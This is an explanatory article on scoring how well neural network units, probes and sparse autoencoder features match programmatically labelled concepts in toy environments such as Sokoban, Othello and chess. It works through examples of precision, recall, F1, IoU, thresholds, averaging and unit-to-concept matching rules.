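# Precision, recall and F1 for matching neural network features to known concepts in toy environments

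## Units, concepts and toy environments

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, often report that some component of a network "represents" a concept. For example, one number inside an image model goes up when the picture contains a dog, or one number inside a chess model goes up when a knight stands on f3. Looking at a few inputs where the number is high gives such a claim some support. A stricter test treats the component as a classifier, counting any value above a cut-off as a yes and comparing the results with the known right answers. Precision is the fraction of yeses that are correct, recall is the fraction of true cases that get a yes, and F1 combines the two into one figure.

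The test requires correct answers, which nobody has for most of what large networks process. Researchers therefore use toy environments (puzzles, board games and artificial data) that are simple enough for a program to decide in every case whether the concept is present. A *unit* is whatever is being scored. A *concept* is a yes-or-no property that a program computes exactly from the state of the environment, such as "there is a target on this square".

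### Neurons, channels and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in that list. Its value changes from input to input, but the weights used to compute it are fixed after training.

Convolutional networks, which suit images and other grids, arrange the numbers in each layer into several channels. Each channel is a grid with one value per square of the board. The network computes the value at a square from that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A channel that responds to a target in the top left corner will therefore also respond to one in the middle, though its response may differ near the edges. Channels are convenient to score because a single 10×10 board provides a hundred yes-or-no cases for each.

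Single neurons often match single concepts poorly, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that networks hold more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations. If that is right, a concept naturally corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations. Researchers look for directions by training probes with labels or sparse autoencoders without them.

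A probe is a classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a concept. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. With several possible answers there is one such sum for each answer $k$,

$$l_k = w_k^\top g,$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ the weights for that answer, and the largest sum wins. The researcher fits the weights on labelled examples, leaving the network itself untouched.

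Probes can only find concepts that someone has already labelled, and they can be very small. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used some probes with 160 weights, which read the 32 activations at one square of a puzzle and choose among five answers. The small size is deliberate, because a large probe might compute the concept from other information in the activations, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

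### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active parts at a time. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a code $f(x)$, usually a longer list than $x$ and mostly zeros. Its decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the standard form that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, took as their baseline, the two steps are

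$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of the code is an SAE feature. It has an activation value, $f_i(x)$, which varies with the input, and a fixed direction, the $i$-th column of $W_d$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation value, sums the results, and adds $b_d$.

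Training lowers the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activation values. The penalty drives most activations to zero. Training doesn't use any predefined concepts, so any match between a feature and a concept such as "knight on f3" is found afterwards.

The average number of features active on one input is called L0. Under the standard method a researcher can set L0 only indirectly, by adjusting the strength of the penalty and training again, and the penalty has the side effect of shrinking the values of the features that stay on. Top-k activation avoids both problems. The idea comes from Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to language models at OpenAI. Their encoder is

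$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})),$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, for example, the list (0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.7, 0.9) becomes (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7, 0). The penalty disappears from the training objective, and L0 equals $k$ by construction. (The code that Gao and colleagues released also sets negative values to zero, which could leave fewer than $k$ active, but they report that the $k$ largest are almost always positive anyway.)

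Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained SAEs of this type on a puzzle-playing network, one square at a time. The input was the 32 activations at a square, and the code was at least sixteen times as long. In the SAE they examined most closely, $k$ was 8, so about eight features are on at every square, even a plain piece of wall. For scoring, a feature counts as "on" only if its activation is above the firing threshold, which many studies set at zero and some set higher.

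### Why games have right answers

There is no agreed list of the features an SAE should find in a language model because, as Karvonen and colleagues explain, it is hard to anticipate which features underlie the model's computation. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) lists "feature" itself among the field's poorly defined concepts. One workaround is to guess which features an SAE should find. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as classifying a text's sentiment or language, that they thought a good SAE should have features for. They acknowledged that this approach relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

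Even with images, where people can say what is in them, a network may not divide up a picture as an annotator would. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE features with attributes that human annotators recorded, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. But "striped belly" might correspond to one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. Attributes in photographs also rarely change one at a time, so it is hard to tell a feature for one attribute from a feature for another that usually accompanies it. To isolate single attributes, Klotz and colleagues had to construct pairs of artificial images that differ in exactly one.

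So two things are missing: reliable labels for any given concept, and a list of the concepts that the network itself uses. A game supplies the first completely. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) recommends chess as a deterministic domain "where the exact world state is known", and the same goes for any game that runs in a simulator. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly define a concept as a function

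$$g : \{\text{game board}\} \to \{0, 1\}.$$

"There is a knight on f3" is one such function. "The bishop on f5 is pinned" is another, and it takes more code to write but is just as precise. The second gap is smaller but remains, because a network could keep track of the board in terms that no chess player has a word for. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions.

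### The three settings

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained and released an agent that plays on 10×10 levels with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring of squares is always wall, leaving an 8×8 playing area. The agent's input is an image with one pixel per tile: black for wall, brown for a box, pink for a target, and green for the player.

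The network is small, with 1.29 million parameters, and follows a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues. It has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each and runs all three layers three times before every move. It is recurrent because it carries its internal state from one move to the next. It was trained by reinforcement learning over two billion steps of play, with a reward for putting a box on a target, a larger one for finishing the level, and a small penalty per step. The layers keep the shape of the board, so every channel has a value for every square. Bush and colleagues studied another agent of the same design, whose input is an 8×8 grid of symbols instead of pixels.

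The second setting uses transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to predict the next token in a sequence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. The input never shows the board or indicates that C4 is next to B4. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did much the same for chess with 16 million games between human players, fed in one character at a time in standard notation.

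These transformers infer any representation of the board from the moves. The labels come from a program that replays the game to reconstruct the board. After each layer, the transformers have one list of 512 numbers per token rather than a grid, and none of those numbers belongs to a particular square. The concept therefore has to specify the square. For a chess model, "knight on f3" and "knight on g3" are separate concepts, whereas in Sokoban "target on this square" is a single concept with a hundred cases per board.

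In the third setting there is no game, and no trained network to interpret either. The researcher picks a set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$, switches on a few of them at random for each sample, and adds them up:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b,$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ (zero when it is off) and $b$ is a constant vector. An SAE then trains on the resulting vectors as though they were a network's activations. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran an early test of this kind with twice as many directions as dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, went up to 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 on at a time. Some of their directions tend to occur together, and some can be on only when a "parent" is on, as "golden retriever" requires "dog".

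The concept here is "direction $i$ is on", and the list of true features is complete because the environment's designers wrote it. This closes both gaps, but it assumes that activations really are sums of such directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this assumption and present their benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE design that fails where the assumption holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model.

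### What the labels describe

Labels in games differ in where the program has to get them. Some describe static objects, such as the four targets of a Sokoban level. The targets never move, so the program can read their positions from the layout once and reuse them at every step.

Other labels describe a changing state. A Sokoban target is solved only while a box stands on it, so the program must check again after each move. In Othello, "this tile has just flipped" requires comparing two successive boards. The same position can also be labelled in different ways. Li and colleagues labelled each Othello tile black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled it "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, so the label of an unflipped disc switches every turn.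 Relabelling the same boards made a large difference to how well linear probes did.

Unlike the other labels, labels for future actions can't be read from the board. To apply a label such as "the agent will move up next step", the researcher has to run the agent, record what it does, and then go back and label the earlier step. Bush and colleagues look further ahead. They label every square by whether the agent will later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. The possible labels are up, down, left, right and never, and they can be assigned only once the episode is over. Each can be turned into a yes-or-no label, for example by treating "up" as yes and the other four as no. Such a concept depends on the rest of the recording as well as the state, so a different agent on the same level would produce different labels.

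A newer example is the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent sorts shapes into four buckets and has to infer the sorting rule from whether each move is accepted. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) label each decision by the shape and bucket the agent chooses.

A person chooses each concept and writes its rule, and code applies the rule to every state, so the term "hand-labelled", which people sometimes use for all these labels, can mislead. One short rule about chess pieces, applied to twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares, gives 768 concepts with an exact answer for every position, whereas an image dataset needs an annotator to judge each picture. "Hand-labelled" can also describe units that researchers have named after inspecting them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up on the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque, Tucker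 and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by eye and gave most of them names, such as "box-movement" or "entity". Each name is a hypothesis about a unit and can be tested against labels computed from the game.

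## Precision, recall and F1 for one unit and one concept

The arithmetic for precision, recall and F1 is the same as for a medical test or a spam filter. Most of the difficulty is in the earlier choices, such as what counts as one case and how high to set the firing threshold.

### Choosing the cases

For a channel or an SAE feature in Sokoban, the natural case is one square at one time step, so thirty steps on a 10×10 board give 3,000 cases. Other concepts apply to the whole position. For example, the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied sometimes "paces", walking in a circle without touching a box. At each time step it is either pacing or not, so the probe they trained for this concept reads the whole board and gives one answer.

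The base rate, π, is the share of cases in which the concept is present, so it depends on which cases are chosen. If 4 of 100 squares are targets, π = 4%. Leaving cases out can change π. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues dropped the first five steps of each episode from their probes' training data because the agent's plan was still forming, but most of the agent's pacing begins in those steps.

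The number of cases also affects how precisely we can estimate the score. Taufeeque and colleagues recomputed each score on 1,000 random resamples of the data to get a margin of error. It was 0.1 percentage points for a probe that reads the future direction of boxes square by square, and 1.8 points for pacing. Margins computed this way are too narrow if the cases repeat each other. Thirty steps of one Sokoban level contain the same four target squares thirty times, so resampling whole levels is safer than resampling single squares.

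### A worked example

Take a 5×5 board with targets on the four squares in bold, and a channel with these activations:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **0.8** |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | **0.7** | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | **0.4** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

With a firing threshold of 0.5, the channel is on at five squares. B2, E3 and D4 hold targets, so they are true positives (TP). D1 and E5 do not, so they are false positives (FP), or false alarms. B5 holds a target but its activation is only 0.4, which makes it a false negative (FN), or miss. The other 19 squares are true negatives (TN). These four counts form the confusion matrix:

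| | Target | No target |
|---|---|---|
| Unit on | TP = 3 | FP = 2 |
| Unit off | FN = 1 | TN = 19 |

The three scores follow directly:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{6}{9} \approx 0.67$$

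False alarms lower precision and misses lower recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the smaller one. For example, a unit with precision 1 and recall 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. In terms of counts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false alarms and misses. For a fixed number of true positives, an extra false alarm therefore lowers F1 exactly as much as an extra miss. This formula also gives an F1 of 0 for a unit that never fires, even though its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero).

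True negatives appear in none of the three formulas. If a target channel is always off on the 36 wall squares around the edge of a Sokoban board, leaving those squares out of the count changes none of its scores, although it raises the base rate from 4% to 6.25%.

F1 depends on which answer counts as "yes". If the concept is changed to "no target here" and the channel counts as firing when its activation is below the threshold, the 19 true negatives become true positives and F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.93. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) criticises F1 for this asymmetry. For sparse units, the usual choice of counting the rare event as "yes" is more demanding.

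### Rare concepts

Unlike precision, recall and F1, accuracy (the share of all cases that the unit gets right) counts true negatives, which outnumber all other outcomes when a concept is rare. The example channel has an accuracy of 88%, but a channel that never fires would get 84%. On a full Sokoban board with four targets, a channel that never fires would get 96%.

Precision has a different problem. Call the share of positive cases in which the unit fires the hit rate $h$ (another name for recall), and the share of negative cases in which it fires the false-alarm rate $f$. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes precision in terms of these two rates and the ratio of positives to negatives, which is equivalent to

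$$\text{precision} = \frac{h}{h + f\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}.$$

A unit with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 would then score as follows at three base rates:

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 4% | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The unit responds to the concept in the same way in every row. When the concept is present in 4% of squares, a hundred squares give 3.6 hits and about one false alarm on average. When it is present in 0.1% of squares, the negatives outnumber the positives so heavily that eleven out of twelve firings are false.

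A gap in F1 between two concepts, or between easy and hard levels, may reflect only how common the concept is. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, 2019) illustrates this by removing a random half of the positive cases, which leaves the true and false positive rates unchanged but lowers precision. One remedy is to convert all scores to a common base rate. Williams tested this by measuring a simple classifier's precision on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then using the conversion to predict its precision with only 500 positives. The predictions closely matched the measured values. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports a frequency-adjusted F1 alongside the plain one because the firing rates of its features differ by orders of magnitude.

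*What the F-measure doesn't measure* recommends informedness, $h - f$, instead. Informedness stays the same if "yes" and "no" swap places. It is 0.89 in every row of the table, including the one where nearly every firing is a false alarm, so for a rare concept it is a poor guide to whether the concept is present when the unit fires.

### The score of a unit that always fires

A unit that is on in every case has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, so

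$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

A unit that always fires has an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the concept's base rate. This is 0.08 at a base rate of 4%, 0.40 at 25% and 0.95 at 90%. Flach and Kull show in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that this is the best a unit without any information about the concept can do. A unit that fires at random with probability $p$ has an expected F1 of $2p\pi/(p+\pi)$, which increases with $p$ up to $p = 1$. An F1 of 0.9 is therefore far above this baseline for a concept with a base rate of 4%, but below it for one with a base rate of 90%.

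Taufeeque and colleagues report that a baseline classifier that always predicts pacing has an F1 of 12.8%. Solving the formula for π gives 0.128/(2 − 0.128), so the agent paces in about 6.8% of the scored steps. Their trained probe reached an F1 of 31.0%, which they call "not much better".

How much better it is depends on the scale. Flach and Kull propose rescaling F1 to

$$FG_1 = \frac{F_1 - \pi}{(1-\pi)\,F_1},$$

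which puts the always-on unit at 0.5 and a perfect one at 1 whatever the base rate. The pacing probe then scores 0.84, which looks respectable. But the rescaling flatters rare concepts: at a base rate of 0.1%, an F1 of only 0.1 already becomes 0.99. Siblini finds the area under the rescaled curve hardly usable for very rare classes. Printing the plain F1 next to its baseline is easier to read, and for pacing it shows a probe that has picked up some information but is still a poor detector.

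Some studies use stricter baselines. Bush and colleagues compare their probes with probes that take only the agent's raw observation as input. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an SAE with random weights, which also accounts for how much the score rises by luck when picking the best of many features.

### Where to put the threshold

The example channel gives quite different scores at different thresholds:

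| Firing threshold | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| always on | 4 | 21 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall. It tends to reduce precision, but here precision recovers a little as the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3, because the next square to switch on holds a target.

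Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count any activation above zero as firing. Klotz and colleagues do the same, because they want a feature to score badly if it represents one concept with small values and another with large ones. *ConceptScope* (2025), which matches SAE features to attributes of photographs, instead uses the threshold with the highest F1 and reports an average F1 of 0.72. For the example channel, a threshold of zero gives an F1 of 0.53 and the best threshold gives at least 0.86, so it would be unfair to compare one unit at zero with another at its best threshold.

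Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed that F1 is highest when the unit fires wherever the concept's probability is at least half the best achievable F1. If the best F1 is 0.8, the threshold is a probability of 0.4. The denominator of F1, $2TP + FP + FN$, equals the number of firings plus the number of positive cases. If the unit fires in one more case, where the concept is present with probability $p$, the numerator grows by $2p$ on average and the denominator by 1, so F1 improves only if $2p$ is larger than the current F1.

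The same rule explains why a unit with no information about the concept gets its highest F1 by always firing: $p$ equals $\pi$ in every case, and $2\pi$ is always more than the F1 it has so far. The best threshold also depends on all the other cases, so one tuned on hard levels may not suit easy ones. Researchers need to tune the threshold on different levels from those they report, because otherwise the score includes some luck.

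### Intersection over union

Studies of image networks often use intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index $J$. It divides the number of cases where the unit fires and the concept is present by the number where at least one of the two holds:

$$J = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

The example channel has $J = 3/6 = 0.5$. $J$ rises whenever F1 does, so the two rank units in the same order, but $J$ is lower than F1 except when both are 0 or 1.

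Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) popularized IoU for this purpose in *Network Dissection*. They took images in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, and compared every channel of a network with 1,197 concepts. For each channel, they set the threshold so that only the top 0.5% of its activations across the dataset counted as firing. They then enlarged the channel's coarse map to the size of the image, summed the intersections and unions over all relevant images, and called the channel a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept was above 0.04.

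An IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 below 0.08. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass this low threshold, and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit.

The threshold partly explains the low values in *Network Dissection*. With it, a channel fires at only 0.5% of positions, so it can't cover much of a common concept. If it fires at about that rate in the scored images, its IoU with a concept that fills 12.5% of their area cannot exceed 0.04, even if every firing is correct. At the same rate, a target channel in Sokoban that fired only on targets would reach a recall of 0.125 and an F1 of 0.22. So these low values do not always mean a poor match, and they are not comparable with F1 scores at a threshold of zero.

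Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. For the units in one network's last convolutional layer that people found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels as descriptive. The raters saw only the image patches with the highest activations, so their judgments are evidence about precision but not recall.

The fixed threshold can even change which concept best matches a unit. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that lowering the threshold favours some categories of label over others. They split each unit's activations into several ranges and look for a separate description of each. They also recommend reporting several measures alongside IoU, including precision, which they call "activation coverage", and recall, which they call "detection accuracy".

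### Weighting and averaging

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. The general version, F-beta, does not:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + FP + \beta^2 FN}.$$

In the Fβ score, a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm when β = 2, and a quarter as much when β = 0.5. In the example, F1 is higher at a threshold of 0.65 than at 0.3 (0.86 against 0.80), but F2 is lower (0.79 against 0.91). Klotz and colleagues use F0.5 when they assemble groups of features for one attribute, because a feature's misses matter less when another feature in the group detects those cases.

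Some concepts have more than two classes. The direction in which the agent will push a box off a square has five, and researchers usually want one score for all of them. Macro averaging computes F1 for each class and takes the mean, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro averaging adds up the confusion matrices and computes F1 from the total. If each case belongs to one class and the classifier picks one class, every mistake is a false alarm for one class and a miss for another, so micro precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with classes of 50, 30 and 20 cases, in which a classifier gets 80 cases right. Its micro F1 is 80.0%, but its macro F1 is 75.7% because it finds half of the smallest class.

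In research on Sokoban, Bush and colleagues report macro F1 for their probes, while Taufeeque and colleagues pool the counts over all answers. Their figures for similar concepts would therefore not be directly comparable even if the two agents were the same.

Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some papers average the F1 scores, while others average precision and recall first and then take the harmonic mean. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one concept has precision 1 and recall 0.02, and another has the two values swapped. Averaging the F1 scores gives about 0.04, but averaging precision and recall first gives 0.51. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that the second version also can't be split into contributions from each class. For a list of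 concepts, the average of the F1 scores is the safer choice, because it is high only when individual concepts have both good precision and good recall.

Flach and Kull reject arithmetic averages of F1 because F1 is itself a harmonic mean, and would average the rescaled $FG_1$ instead. Lipton and colleagues warn that a common concept gets a high F1 even from a unit that is always on, while a rare one can score anywhere from almost 0 to 1. Rare concepts therefore account for most of the variation in a macro average, although every concept formally has the same weight.

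### Scores without a threshold

Several measures use the activations directly and need no chosen threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random positive case has a higher activation than a random negative one. In the example, the four targets and 21 other squares form 84 pairs, and the target has the higher activation in 82 of them, so AUROC is 0.98. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 0.92. The Pearson correlation between the activations and the labels (1 for a target, 0 otherwise) is 0.78.

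AUROC is so high because most of the pairs are easy to rank. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing concepts, but like informedness it can be close to 1 while most firings are false positives. Researchers often recommend AUPRC instead for rare concepts. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not better in general. AUPRC can unduly favor improvements in the parts of the data where positives are more common. On a game board, those would be the squares where the concept is often true.

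Neither area measures how well the unit does at any particular threshold, which matters if the claim is that the concept is present when the unit is on. Correlation has a different drawback, since a unit that separates the two classes perfectly still gets a lower correlation if its activation varies a lot among the positive cases.

### Sanity tests of the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures. They start with a unit that fires for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit has a recall of 1 for "dog", because it fires for every dog, and a precision of 1 for "animal", because everything it fires for is an animal. A concept that is too narrow can therefore have perfect recall, and one that is too broad can have perfect precision, but F1 and IoU reach 1 only for "pet".

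Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests on units from vision and language models. The first deletes a random half of a concept's positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should drop in both tests. The table gives the share of units for which the measure dropped by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table treats the unit as the classifier, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their "precision" and "recall" are swapped relative to the table's.

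| Measure | Drops when half the labels go | Drops when the labels double |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The pass mark was 90% on both tests and on a theoretical version with ideal units. F1, IoU and correlation passed. AUPRC in this form was borderline because it failed the theoretical version when the concept was present in half of all cases.

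Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit matches a concept perfectly and the concept is present in 0.1% of cases. Deleting half the positive labels turns half of the unit's firings into false alarms, so precision falls from 1 to 0.5, but the false-alarm rate rises only from 0 to 0.05%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of negatives on which the unit stays off, therefore hardly changes. Informedness is the same quantity on a different scale, so it has the same weakness.

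Passing is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units whose concept they already knew, mostly output neurons of classifiers. They scored each measure by how reliably it ranked correct pairs of unit and concept above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. F1 and IoU scored 0.81, recall 0.80 and precision 0.67. They attribute correlation's lead to the information that a threshold discards and to the difficulty of finding one threshold setting that suits every unit. They caution that output neurons may not be typical, but the result is a good reason to report correlation alongside F1.

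To save on labelling, some studies of language models compute correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are those with the highest activations. Correlation failed the second test on such a sample, dropping for only 60% of units, because the sample contains too few cases where the concept is present and the unit is off. This sampling is unnecessary in a game, where a program can label every case with almost no effort.

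## Deciding which unit goes with which concept

The scores so far apply to a unit already paired with a concept, but researchers usually have to find the pairs themselves. The Sokoban agent's 96 channels and ten concepts make 960 possible pairs, and an SAE with 8,192 features would make 81,920 with the same concepts. A matching rule determines which unit to score against which concept, and different rules can give different answers for the same units.

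Take five Sokoban boards with four boxes and four targets each, and suppose that eight of the boxes stand on targets. Of the 500 squares, 12 hold only a box, 8 a box on a target, 12 only a target, and 468 neither. Four units fire on these numbers of squares:

| Unit | Box only (12) | Box on target (8) | Target only (12) | Neither (468) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
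| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Their F1 scores for three concepts are:

| Concept | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Target | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Box on target | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

### Matching single units

Write $F(u,c)$ for the F1 of unit $u$ on concept $c$. The first rule takes the best unit for each concept:

$$u^*(c) = \arg\max_u F(u,c).$$

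This rule matches A to both "box" and "target", and D to "box on target". Under this rule, A can match both concepts even though it does not distinguish a box from a target. The average F1 is 0.80. Coverage, a common score for chess and Othello models, is an average of this kind.

The reverse rule takes the best concept for each unit:

$$c^*(u) = \arg\max_c F(u,c).$$

Matching each unit to its best concept assigns A and B to "box", C to "target" and D to "box on target", and the average over the four units is 0.76. This average measures how well the concepts account for the units, whereas the first average measures how well the units account for the concepts. The two rules also give different matches for "target", because its best unit is A but A's best concept is "box".

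Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, using artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points and some clusters overlapped. For some concepts, the units that were on throughout the cluster were also on throughout a neighbouring one. When they selected a unit for such a concept and then looked up the unit's best concept, they got a different concept 83% of the time with ReLU SAEs and 80% with top-k SAEs. For the neighbouring concepts, this happened less than 5% of the time.

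One-to-one assignment prevents a unit from serving two concepts. It gives each concept $c$ a different unit $\sigma(c)$ and maximizes the total score:

$$\max_\sigma \sum_c F(\sigma(c), c), \qquad \sigma(c) \neq \sigma(c') \text{ whenever } c \neq c'.$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every combination. Here it assigns B to "box", A to "target" and D to "box on target". A is the best unit for "box", but B is nearly as good, while "target" has no comparable substitute for A. The scores for "box" and "target" add up to 1.47 this way, against 1.41 if "box" is matched with A and "target" with C. One drawback is that each concept's match depends on the other concepts in the list. Without "target", "box" would be matched with A.

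*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares the two approaches on a related problem, pairing the features of two SAEs by the similarity of their directions. The average similarity was only slightly higher when features could share a partner than when the Hungarian algorithm matched them one-to-one. When a feature had a closer partner than its one-to-one match, the algorithm had assigned that partner to another feature.

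### Groups joined by "or"

A concept may also be spread over several units. A group joined by "or" fires when at least one member fires. Unit C responds to free targets and unit D to boxes on targets, so "C or D" fires on 17 of the 20 targets, with four false alarms. Its F1 is 0.83, compared with 0.72 for the best single unit. Adding a member can never lower a group's recall, but it can add false alarms.

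Tan and colleagues build such groups for the Game of Hidden Rules by requiring a minimum precision from each member. With $z_j$ the activation of SAE feature $j$, the group for concept $c$ is

$$D_c(\tau) = \{\,j : P(c \mid z_j > 0) \geq \tau\,\}.$$

They then plot the group's recall against the required precision $\tau$, counting a decision with the concept as recalled if any member fires on it. Raising $\tau$ removes members, so recall stays level or falls. The concepts are the four shapes and four buckets the agent can choose, and the sample is 10,000 held-out activations.

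| Concepts | Average recall, $\tau$ from 0.30 to 0.98 | Recall at $\tau = 0.8$ | Group precision at $\tau = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

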